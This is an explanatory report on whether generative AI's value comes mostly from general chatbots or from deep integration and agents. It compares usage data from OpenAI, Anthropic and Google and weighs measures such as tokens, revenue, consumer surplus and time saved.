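# Does most of the value of AI come from general chat or from deep integration?

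## What is being compared, and what counts as value?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other content from instructions in ordinary language. Most widely used products run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to compose a reply. The best-known product is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot compete with it.

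An office worker can type a question into ChatGPT and copy the answer into a letter. A bank can connect the same model to its customer records and let it handle requests that no employee reads. Companies, investors and economists disagree about which kind of use creates more value. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but a good part arises because they use "chat", "integration" and "value" in different senses.

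### Four forms of use

General chat is open-ended conversation with an off-the-shelf assistant, where the person carries the result into their own work. For example, a tenant asks ChatGPT how to word a complaint to a landlord, requests a few rounds of changes, then pastes the last version into an email and sends it themselves. In *Managing the Two Faces of Generative AI*, van der Meulen and Wixom (2024) report that one executive called the gains from such use "productivity shaves", a few minutes off each task.

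An embedded assistant is built into software that people already use and makes suggestions while they work. Adobe has put one in Acrobat, its PDF reader, so someone with a forty-page lease open can ask for the notice period without leaving the document. Office suites and code editors have similar assistants.

In an automated pipeline, software calls a model as one step of a process, usually without anyone at the firm taking part in the exchange. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI* reports that Fin Voice, a telephone support system from the customer-service software company Intercom, resolves 53% of calls without a human. Pipelines reach the model through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and is billed by use. Anthropic therefore treats its API traffic as a view of how early-adopting businesses use AI.

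An agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out many steps itself, using tools, files and other software. For example, a shop owner might give an agent a folder of receipts and ask for a spreadsheet of the quarter's expenses. The agent opens the files, reads the amounts, fills in the spreadsheet and checks the totals. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both agents. Codex was originally meant for programmers, but people now also use it for documents and data analysis.

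Deep integration, a fifth term, describes a set-up more than a product. It means connecting AI to an organisation's own data, permissions and procedures, so that work runs through the AI. Pipelines usually need a good deal of integration. Embedded assistants vary, since one may have access only to the open document and another to all of the company's mail and files. The shop owner's agent has almost no integration, but the same agent would have a lot if it were allowed to post entries in a large firm's accounts.

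### Two distinctions inside one phrase

Comparing chat with integration mixes two questions: whether a product is off the shelf or custom-built, and whether it converses or acts.

van der Meulen and Wixom are mostly concerned with origin and purpose. From roundtables with seventy data and technology executives, and twenty-three interviews, they separate generative AI "tools" from "solutions". Tools are general by design, and employees find the uses for themselves; ChatGPT and the Acrobat assistant both belong here. Solutions serve a particular group and a business goal, like a call-centre system that follows the tone and content of a conversation and coaches the employee during the call. An organisation can buy a solution ready-made, "boost" a vendor's model with its own data, or build and run the whole thing. Boosting often means retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up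 relevant company documents and adds them to the prompt. So there is no clean break between off-the-shelf and custom. A bought solution comes off a vendor's shelf and still belongs to one process.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's records, contrasts conversation with action. In a conversational tool the model replies to what the user asks, whereas an agentic tool takes on delegated work by running commands, inspecting files and changing documents. Anthropic (2026) found that the median session that produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat window or in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code contained one human prompt. Claude Code also ran on stronger models more often, but a gap in autonomy remained when Anthropic compared sessions on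 the same model, so the product appears to shape behaviour independently of the model. The literature often calls these two ways of working augmentation, which Anthropic (2026) describes as collaborative interaction, and automation, which means handing the AI a task to complete.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells:

| | Conversation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | ChatGPT answers a question | Codex or Claude Code completes a task |
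| Custom-built | A company chatbot answers from the staff handbook | A claims system reads, sorts and settles routine claims |

Some software is tailored to an organisation but still used through chat. For example, the bank BBVA built more than 4,000 custom GPTs, according to eWeek. These are versions of ChatGPT that an organisation sets up with its own instructions and documents.

The top right-hand cell, which includes Codex, causes most of the confusion. Anyone can subscribe to Codex without hiring consultants or running an integration project. Someone comparing generic products with bespoke ones will therefore correctly count its successes for the generic side, while someone comparing chat with delegation will correctly count them against chat. Product names don't cleanly separate chat from delegation either. Johnston and colleagues report that in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT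 turns and 60.3% of Codex turns called an outside tool.

### Seven measures of value

Seven measures turn up in arguments about AI's value, and they record benefits to different people.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who used a product in some period | How heavily they use it; pipelines that run without staff |
| Tokens | The small units of text that models read and write | Whether anyone needed the text |
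| Revenue | What customers pay the sellers of AI | Free use, and any benefit above the price |
| Consumer surplus | What a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay | Gains to employers and sellers; harm to third parties |
| Time saved | Hours that a task no longer takes | What people do with those hours |
| Output | Work finished, or goods and services produced | The cost of producing it |
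| Profit | A firm's income minus its costs | Gains that pass to customers and staff |

Productivity means output per hour worked, though many writers use the word loosely for several of these. Saving an hour raises productivity only if someone uses that hour to produce more or the firm pays for fewer hours.

Counting users is the easiest approach but also the crudest, because it gives regular and rare users the same weight. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of American users surveyed in March 2026 used generative AI regularly and about 15% rarely.

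Counting tokens corrects for that and also captures machine-to-machine traffic, but the result depends on how one averages. Among engineers with organisational accounts outside OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found that the average engineer generated 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT. Yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens those engineers generated. The figures differ because most engineers in the sample had not taken up Codex, while those who had were using it very heavily.

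Token use may not track value, since even a short answer about a drug interaction can be worth a great deal. Anthropic matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to occupations and found that better-paid work generally used more tokens. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

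Token counts become a worse measure of value once they become a target. In April, Fortune (2026) described a leaderboard that a Meta employee had built to rank the company's top 250 token users, with titles such as "Token Legend". Engineers there told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that many developers were running an agent that used up tokens with little or no result. Meta and Amazon soon dropped their internal rankings because staff had been setting bots to useless tasks, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Fortune (2026). These anecdotes come from a few technology companies, where enthusiasm ran highest, and don't show that most tokens are wasted, but they do show that a rise in token use can't be read as an equal rise in value.

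Revenue reflects people's decisions to pay, but it also includes wasteful spending. According to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), the fashion for heavy token use raised income at Anthropic and OpenAI, while customers' costs rose without a similar rise in productivity. Revenue also leaves out everything people get for free. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured only about 3% of the total social return on major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. If AI is similar, sellers' revenue is a poor guide to the size of the benefit, and possibly to where it falls.

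Economists use consumer surplus to capture value that revenue misses. It is the gap between the most a person would pay for something and the price they do pay, so a free chatbot that someone would pay $30 a month for yields $30 of surplus a month and no revenue. Since many people already have chatbots, Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead asked people whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum, set at one of seven levels from $1 to $500. The shares who refused at each level give a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, adds that a person who gives up a product also stops paying for it, so the sum they demand is already net of the price.

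The method favors general chat because its question names chatbots. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, respondents may not think of the AI inside search results or customer-service lines, and the survey does not attempt to measure what sellers gain, or side effects such as lost expertise. An insurer's automated claims system could save millions and barely affect the survey's estimate. The offers also stopped at an arbitrary $500, which 12% of respondents turned down, so the average would be higher if the offers had gone further.

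Workplace value can be measured as time saved, output or profit, and a gain can shrink at each step from one to the next. Johnston and colleagues cite a workplace trial that randomly assigned people an AI helper for email, meetings and writing. The tool saved them time, but the researchers found limited evidence that it changed how much work they did or what kind. Greater output may not be valuable either, because, as Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings told the Associated Press, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI." Profit eventually excludes unwanted output if customers won't pay for it, but it can fall in the year a firm pays for new systems and rise only later. Where competitors all adopt the same tool, customers may receive the gain through lower prices.

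### An invented firm

The answer can depend heavily on how value is measured, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a firm gives a general chat assistant to 900 staff, and each saves 20 minutes a day. That is 300 hours, worth $15,000 a day at $50 an hour. The firm also runs an automated pipeline that answers 2,000 customer requests a day. The firm used to pay an outside call centre for each request, and the pipeline saves $6 a request, or $12,000 a day.

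Chat leads on users, 900 to none, and on staff hours saved, 300 to none. If every saved minute is worth a minute's pay, chat also leads in dollars, $15,000 to the pipeline's $12,000. But if only half of the saved time becomes output, and the rest goes to longer breaks, slower mornings or unnecessary polishing of slides, chat yields $7,500 and the pipeline leads. Since $12,000 is 80% of $15,000, chat leads in dollars only if more than 80% of the saved time turns into something the firm values.

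The pipeline's saving may be overstated too. If one request in five comes back to the call centre at the old cost, the saving drops to $9,600 a day, and chat needs only 64% conversion to match it. If the pipeline cost $600,000 to build, its first fifty days of savings at the full $12,000 a day would only repay that cost. Over those fifty days, chat would be more profitable even at half conversion, leaving aside subscription fees. Staff may also love the assistant for reasons these calculations don't include.

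No one in this example disputes the facts, but the ranking still depends on the conversion rate, the failure rate and the time period. A count of users doesn't include any of these.

### The claim in two forms

The claim that general chat matters most has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that general chat has produced most of the value of AI so far. The strong form adds that it will continue to do so.

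Support for the weak form usually starts from adoption. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), an MIT report often cited for the claim, found general chatbots in use at far more companies than task-specific systems. The strong form also needs a reason why this pattern should persist, and the software engineer Goedecke offers one. He argues that most of what people want from a language model is generic, such as answers, advice, or someone to confess to. He concludes that the best chatbot is the model itself, and that if a company wraps the model in its own chatbot, its customers will go back to ChatGPT.

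That argument works well against second-rate chatbots but less well against pipelines, whose users never wanted a conversation. In *Building AI products*, the technology analyst Evans compares AI to the electric motor, a general-purpose technology that people buy inside products such as drills, washing machines and blenders. On this view, chat is an early stage, and the value moves into products built for particular uses. In slides from May 2026, Evans (2026) called chat a terrible interface and said that general use needs apps, though he labelled the thesis provisional. OpenAI (2025) drew a similar lesson from steam engines and semiconductors, which became economically significant once firms had turned the underlying capability into uses at scale. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells to firms that would build such uses for AI.

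The weak form can be true and the strong form false if chat arrived first because it needs no preparation. Records of past use can test the weak form directly, but they bear on the strong form only through trends and through evidence about what holds integration back and whether those obstacles are shrinking. Agents complicate the test in a way that better data will not resolve. If ChatGPT kept gaining tools until it mostly took actions, it would still be an off-the-shelf product that opens with an empty text box, so both sides could claim to have been right.

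## What do people use general chatbots for?

The fullest account of what people do with general chatbots comes from OpenAI's own records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks the consumer product from its launch to July 2025, by which time about one in ten of the world's adults had adopted it. Members of OpenAI's economic research team wrote the paper with university researchers, including the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release, and Anthropic and Google have studied their own chatbots in similar ways.

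### How researchers study conversations they never read

*What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a study of about 1.58 million messages drawn at random from more than 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and the middle of 2025. All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans, so the study excludes accounts that employers buy for their staff.

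Software first removed names and other identifying details. A language model then labelled each message by topic, whether it concerned work, and the kind of result the user wanted. The model was also given the ten messages before it, since "make it shorter" means little on its own. No researcher read any of the messages. To connect use with people's occupations, the team used a "data clean room". HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* describes this as an arrangement in which an outside vendor held the records and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals for groups.

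The companies could not check the model's labels against correct answers. Nobody can tell for certain whether a question about a spreadsheet formula came from an accountant or from the treasurer of a tennis club, and the model had no information about users' jobs. The companies therefore compared the model's labels with those of human raters. Deming, who reviewed the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google studies in a podcast episode in August 2026, reports that the raters agreed with the model more often than they agreed with one another. So the labels are probably about as good as a person's, but some categories are not clearly defined.

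### Personal use has outgrown work

By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day, and adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of them, the Harvard Gazette (2025) reported. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but other messages grew about eightfold. Most of the growth in personal use came from existing users finding new things to ask, rather than from newcomers with different interests.

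Three topics made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages. Practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness, accounted for 28.3%, writing for 28.1% and looking up information for 21.3%. About one message in ten involved tutoring, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2%, less than half the share for tutoring.

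The newer figures come from OpenAI Signals, the data release that grew out of the study. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers messages from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals generally manage themselves. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all 24 files of the October release, which is based on a million messages a month.

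| Share of individual ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Looking things up has drawn roughly level with writing, at about one message in five, as Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes.

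The last row of the table shows non-work use at 67.8% in September 2026, below the 73% that Chatterji and colleagues found for mid-2025. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out that the two series aren't comparable because OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample and restated the earlier months. The gap is therefore not evidence of a shift back toward work use. Rijo also reports that about three quarters of messages on the Free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on the low-cost Go plan.

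Some of the fall in work use comes from people moving to other products. Signals excludes Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that technical work is probably shifting to coding agents. By a rough calculation, if technical help had kept its 2024 share of messages and all the extra requests had concerned work, the work share in September 2026 would have been about 38.5% instead of 32.2%. The departure of programmers could therefore explain about a third of the drop since July 2024. The rest reflects people's growing use of ChatGPT outside work.

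ChatGPT's audience has also kept growing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, put it at 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and nearly 700 million that August (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had passed a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In December, the company reported about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers across consumer and business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). According to OpenAI research cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, someone with two accounts or several devices can be counted more than once, so the true number of people is probably somewhat lower.

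People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The sample excludes people who opened an account and then sent nothing for 28 days, so it makes the average new user look slightly more active than they are.

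### Why the study stresses decision support

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted back, using three categories that OpenAI (2026) shares in Signals. "Asking" means seeking information or advice to understand something or make a decision. "Doing" means requesting a finished product, such as a cover letter or code. "Expressing" covers everything else, such as sharing feelings or playing a role. A landlord's question about whether a deposit clause is enforceable counts as asking, and a request to rewrite the clause counts as doing.

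OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of all messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Among work messages, doing is the largest category, at 56%. Much of that is writing, which makes up about 40% of work messages. About two thirds of those writing requests are to edit, critique, translate or otherwise rework existing text rather than write new text.

The paper concludes that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. If that is right, the chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it. A sales manager who asks why a client might be stalling still has to decide what to do, and the benefit is a better decision. Better decisions would be worth most in jobs where a single one affects a lot of money or many other people's work.

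Several findings support this reading. Asking grew faster than doing, and OpenAI reports that it was also rated more highly. When the researchers matched work messages to O*NET, the US government's database of job activities, "making decisions and solving problems" ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data to rank. In the first quarter of 2026, that activity accounted for 21.6% of American work messages, ahead of creative thinking at 15.6%, according to *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages in a year, while computer tasks fell from 11.7% to 6.7%.

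How often people use chatbots for a task is weak evidence of how much value they get from it. Someone could ask for advice all day and still make the same decisions, while one good contract draft could save them a lawyer's fee. The most common activity accounts for only about a fifth of work messages, and by the paper's count, most work messages are requests to produce something. "Largely decision support" describes general chat as a whole better than chat at work, where editing and drafting matter at least as much.

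OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) presents AI use as shifting from asking questions to getting work done. Its main figure is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This figure compares two settings, so it can't show a shift over time. Since work has become a smaller part of individual use, the overall mix could have moved towards asking.

People also use chatbots for work outside their own occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of all work messages concerned tasks that historically belonged to another occupation. Among messages specific enough to tie to an occupation, the share was 43.5%. A café owner who asks for help with a lease, an advertisement and a broken website in one week would fit this pattern. A system built for one process couldn't handle that range of tasks, so this finding may be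 the best argument in the usage data for the value of generality. The study relies on records of requests, however, so it can't show whether the help was any good.

### Claude's users bring more work

In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic classified about 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. At weekends, use shifted from business letters, marketing copy and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

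Anthropic also sorted conversations by what came out of them. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth. The mix depends heavily on purpose:

- Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), then explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%).
- Coursework also led with documents and reports (21%), with explanations close behind (20%).
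- Personal conversations mostly produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%), and only 6% ended in a document.

Plans and strategies were split between work (44%) and personal use (49%), since the category includes plans for business launches as well as travel itineraries and workout schedules.

Claude's use differs from ChatGPT's partly because their users differ. Claude's early adopters were highly technical, and computing and mathematical occupations still account for roughly 30% of its use, compared with 4% of American employment. Women made up only 12% of the respondents whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their Claude sessions, while users with typically feminine first names sent 51.8% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026. Claude also has a much smaller audience, estimated at 245 million monthly users in figures Deming cites. A product that people seek out for programming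 or office work will naturally have a larger share of work use than one that a tenth of the world's adults had already adopted by mid-2025.

The other causes are differences in how the companies count use, which make the gap look wider than it is. OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations. If someone sends twenty messages about a troubled marriage in one conversation and a single message in another to have a report summarised, that person's use is 95% personal by messages but 50% by conversations. Anthropic also treats coursework as a third category, while OpenAI has only two and counts homework as non-work. Finally, Anthropic's figures include its agent Cowork, while OpenAI's exclude its agent Codex.

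Personal use has been rising on Claude too, reaching 42% of conversations in Anthropic's March 2026 report. Deming concludes from the three companies' studies that people use their chatbots in almost the same way. That seems right about the kind of help people want, but less so about how much of it is for work.

In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed about 15 million interactions across the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and Google's API. They found AI use in 70% of occupations, but the average worker used it for only 21% of tasks, as reported in Axios' *Google* (2026).

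Counting conversations equally also hides how much they vary in length. In Anthropic's data, a typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one from the lowest-paid third. People took 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. Part of the reason is that tasks from better-paid occupations tend to call for outputs that take more tokens. Building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation takes about a fifth as many. Differences in the type of output explain about 44% of the link between tokens and wages.

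Anthropic takes this as a sign that people use more compute for more valuable work and stay involved when the stakes are higher. Their continued involvement fits the idea of chat as support for someone's judgment. The link between compute and value needs more caution, because the wages are those of the occupation that normally does the task and may be unrelated to the person typing. A student's request for a marketing plan for a start-up idea would be assigned a marketing manager's wage, even if the start-up never opens.

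### What usage records leave out

Chat records don't show what people do with the replies. A restaurant manager who asks for a new staff rota might adopt it unchanged, spend an hour correcting it or abandon it, and all three could leave the same trace in the data. Follow-up messages give some hints about satisfaction, but satisfied and annoyed users may both stop typing.

Company logs don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A request for a lentil soup recipe and a question about whether a rash needs a doctor each count as one message, even though the first person could have found a recipe on the web in a minute or two and the second may have had nobody else to ask that night. Measuring the difference the chatbot made requires comparing users with similar people who don't have it, but the logs cover only users. Each company's logs also leave out what a person does after switching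 to a competitor, such as from ChatGPT to Gemini, halfway through a task.

The effect of the missing business accounts is easier to estimate. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users and more than 900 million weekly users overall, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from the Chinese technology site DoNews. Even if those business users sent only work messages, each would have to send about 35 times as many as the average individual user to bring work up to half of all ChatGPT messages at September's rates. People typing into a chat window are unlikely to send that many, though the number of business seats has probably grown since February. Personal use would very likely remain the majority of ChatGPT conversations even with the business accounts included. The calculation does not cover Codex or the API, where people and programs generate far more text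 per user.

Signals also excludes users who opt out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations. People who handle confidential material at work have a reason to opt out, which would lower the measured share of work use a little further.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are studying products they sell, and they decide which tables to release. OpenAI publishes its classifier instructions and lets anyone download the totals, but outsiders can't draw their own sample of messages to check the results. Deming discloses that he co-wrote OpenAI's paper and says no AI lab has ever paid him. The finding that most use is personal is easier to trust than the conclusions about economic value, because a company trying to sell to employers gains little from reporting that two thirds of its individual traffic is unrelated to work.

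Researchers can also ask users for their chat histories instead of relying on the companies. A second paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) is based on 202,590 conversations that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan shared for payment. The researchers could work with whole conversations and were not limited to a company's categories. But the participants all did paid online piecework, two thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil.

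## How much use has moved from chat to agents and automated systems?

OpenAI's published chat records exclude the requests that programs send through its API and the use of its agent, Codex. Separate studies cover some of this missing use. OpenAI has compared Codex with ChatGPT, and Anthropic has tracked how people and programs use Claude. A small minority of users has taken up agents, but in organisations those users now generate most of the text.

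Like the chat records, nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell AI, which gain if employers see heavy use as a sign of a well-run firm.

### Few people, most of the text

The most detailed study is by Johnston and colleagues, all OpenAI staff or paid contractors. It compares Codex with ChatGPT in three groups: individual accounts on personal plans, organisational accounts on the Business and Enterprise plans that employers buy, and OpenAI's own workers. Those workers know the models well, face no limits on use and share tips with colleagues, so the study treats them as a preview of agent use when there are few obstacles.

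The study measures the share of people active on either product in the past 28 days who used Codex at least once, and the share of the two products' combined output tokens that came from Codex.

| Population, June 2026 | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | almost all | 99.8% |

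The two columns differ so much because Codex users generate far more text. Suppose 1,000 active users in organisations generate 1,000 units of text. The 173 who use Codex generate 633 units with it, about 3.7 each. The remaining 367 units come from ChatGPT, about 0.37 for each of the 1,000 people. Codex therefore produces about ten times as much text per user as ChatGPT. This assumes that everyone uses ChatGPT, but the ratio would still be above eight if no Codex user did. Among individual accounts, the same calculation gives a ratio of about twenty or more.

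An agent also writes a lot of text that nobody reads. If a shop owner asks Codex why the checkout page keeps failing, it may write search commands, a test and two unsuccessful repairs before it fixes the problem. ChatGPT's output is mostly the answer. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) acknowledges that Codex's share of tokens reflects both how often people use it and how much text each task produces.

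The token shares therefore don't show which product is worth more. In organisations, ChatGPT would match Codex in total value if its average token were worth 1.7 times as much as a Codex token. That seems quite possible, given how much of an agent's output is intermediate work. Among individuals, Codex would match ChatGPT only if its average token were worth about five times as much as a ChatGPT token. That seems less likely, since fewer than 1% of them use Codex.

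The study covers only OpenAI's products. A programmer who asks ChatGPT questions and does all their coding in Claude Code would count as someone who only chats, so the user shares probably understate overall use of agents. The comparison also leaves out automated pipelines.

### Growth beyond programmers

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who use it mainly for something other than software development. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that, since August 2025, the number of these users had risen 137-fold among individual accounts, 189-fold among organisational accounts and 12-fold inside OpenAI. A model sorted users into developers and others based on their requests. Johnston and colleagues compared its labels with job titles for a small sample of employees and found that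 it had classed over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers.

These multiples are so large because they start from a tiny base. At first people could use Codex only by typing commands, so few lawyers or recruiters had any reason to try it. Adding up the study's detailed categories shows that developers still made up about two thirds of organisational Codex users in June 2026, and nearly three fifths of individual ones. The average legal worker in an organisation generated just 1.9% of their tokens in Codex, but a few heavy users raised Codex's share of all the tokens that legal staff generated to 17.6%.

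People also use chat and agents for different work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, an August 2026 report on its business customers, sampled more than 10 million messages. Writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT, while nearly three quarters of messages to agents were for coding or for operating computer systems or other agents. Many of the people sending those messages were not programmers. In design teams, for example, coding accounted for almost 60% of messages to agents.

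Some of the growth in agents is therefore new work rather than work moved from chat. A marketing manager who has Codex build a sales dashboard might previously have waited weeks for the IT department or gone without, and may still ask ChatGPT to tidy up a press release. A rising Codex share reflects both new work and work moved from chat, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two.

### How Codex took over inside OpenAI

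OpenAI's own workers switched to Codex recently. Through August 2025, the average worker generated less than 10% of their tokens in it. Engineers switched first, and by December the average engineer was using Codex for most of their output. Legal and recruiting staff were hardly using it in January 2026. Their Codex share rose gradually to about 20% by early April, and Johnston and colleagues found that it then rose to about 75% within a month. OpenAI was training staff and collecting their feedback at the time, so better software alone can't explain the increase.

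OpenAI reports that the amount of text staff generated also rose between November 2025 and June 2026, increasing 56-fold for the median researcher, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal.

An increase of that size can shrink chat's share of use to almost nothing even if nobody chats less. If a worker who used only ChatGPT keeps asking it as many questions while Codex raises their total token output thirtyfold, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to about 3%. The actual share at OpenAI is lower, at 0.2% of all tokens, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work there. But the heaviest users dominate that total. The average OpenAI worker generates more than 85% of their tokens in Codex, which could leave a fair amount of chat.

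Johnston and colleagues observe that outside organisations now look much as OpenAI did in the second half of 2025, when engineers had moved to agents and most other departments had not. That puts them about nine months behind OpenAI, but they may not change at the same pace. Unlike OpenAI, a hospital or an insurer has a limited supply of tokens, and few of its staff work near the people who built the tool.

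### Longer tasks and several agents at once

People are also giving Codex bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI, using a random 0.1% of individual accounts that allow OpenAI to train on their data. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Users tend to hand over the biggest piece of work first and refine it afterwards. The first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to exceed an hour.

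The estimates come from GPT-5 mini, a small language model that reads the conversation and gives a time in minutes. The researchers tested it on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records how quickly people solve each problem. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score (1 would be a perfect correlation). Its estimates were generally longer than those solvers' times, but the solvers were mostly competitive programmers and faster than an ordinary professional.

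So the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, at least in programming. The test doesn't show that a request labelled "eight hours" would take eight hours, and a self-contained puzzle is a poor guide to tasks like reconciling a year of invoices. OpenAI describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact". The tenfold rise in the share making very long requests is too large to be explained by noise in the labels, but the true share could be much higher or lower than reported.

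The statistic counts users who made at least one long request, so it can rise simply because people make more requests. If one request in a hundred is long, someone who makes ten a month has about a 10% chance of making a long one, and someone who makes forty has about a 33% chance. Part of the increase could therefore come from heavier use of Codex with no change in the typical task. The estimates are also based on what people asked for, so they may include requests that produced nothing useful.

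Codex lets people start a second task while the first is running. In the week before 11 June, 63.9% of individual Codex users and 67.4% of organisational ones never had two tasks running at once for more than 30 seconds. At OpenAI, only 10.7% worked one task at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while those at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day across many agents. The typical user outside OpenAI still used Codex only occasionally.

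A person who starts five tasks also has five results to check, and the Codex study does not measure how much correcting its users do. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions in which open-source programmers worked with coding agents and did a good deal of correcting. Delegating a task in one message may just postpone the back-and-forth until the agent has finished.

### Most firms have not followed

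The gap between OpenAI's heaviest business users and its typical ones widened in the first half of 2026. *Enterprise signals* compares the top tenth of firms by output tokens per active user, which OpenAI calls frontier firms, with "typical" firms between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June. OpenAI ranks the firms again each month, so the groups may not contain the same firms in both months.

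The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. Typical firms looked similar across industries, and their token use had only roughly doubled or tripled over the year. OpenAI infers from this that many organisations still rely on simple chat assistants.

A firm could reach the top tenth mostly by switching products. If each Codex user generates ten times as much text as the average ChatGPT user, a firm where 73% of people use Codex will generate 8.3 times as many tokens per person as one where nobody does. The gap would then mainly measure how far each firm has moved to agents. It doesn't show that frontier firms get 8.3 times as much done, and OpenAI itself calls tokens an imperfect measure of value. OpenAI also found that American public companies that had bought ChatGPT for their staff had more assets, more employees and higher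 research spending than those that hadn't, so any advantage they show may predate their use of AI.

A firm can use many tokens without much deep integration. OpenAI tracks "skills", which are reusable instructions for a task, and "plugins", which can bundle skills with connections to company data and tools. A sales plugin might combine a team's playbook with its customer records so that an agent can prepare a tailored proposal. In a given week, 21% of active users at frontier firms, which use the most tokens, used a plugin, compared with 9% at typical firms. For skills, the figures were 19% and 3%. At OpenAI, 95% used a plugin.

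Agents can also reach a company's internal material without plugins. A programmer who opens Codex in the firm's code repository has already given it a large body of that material. Sales and legal staff usually need separate connections, and the low plugin figures suggest that agents are spreading faster than these connections are. The connections are catching up among people who already use agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between 1 March and 11 June 2026.

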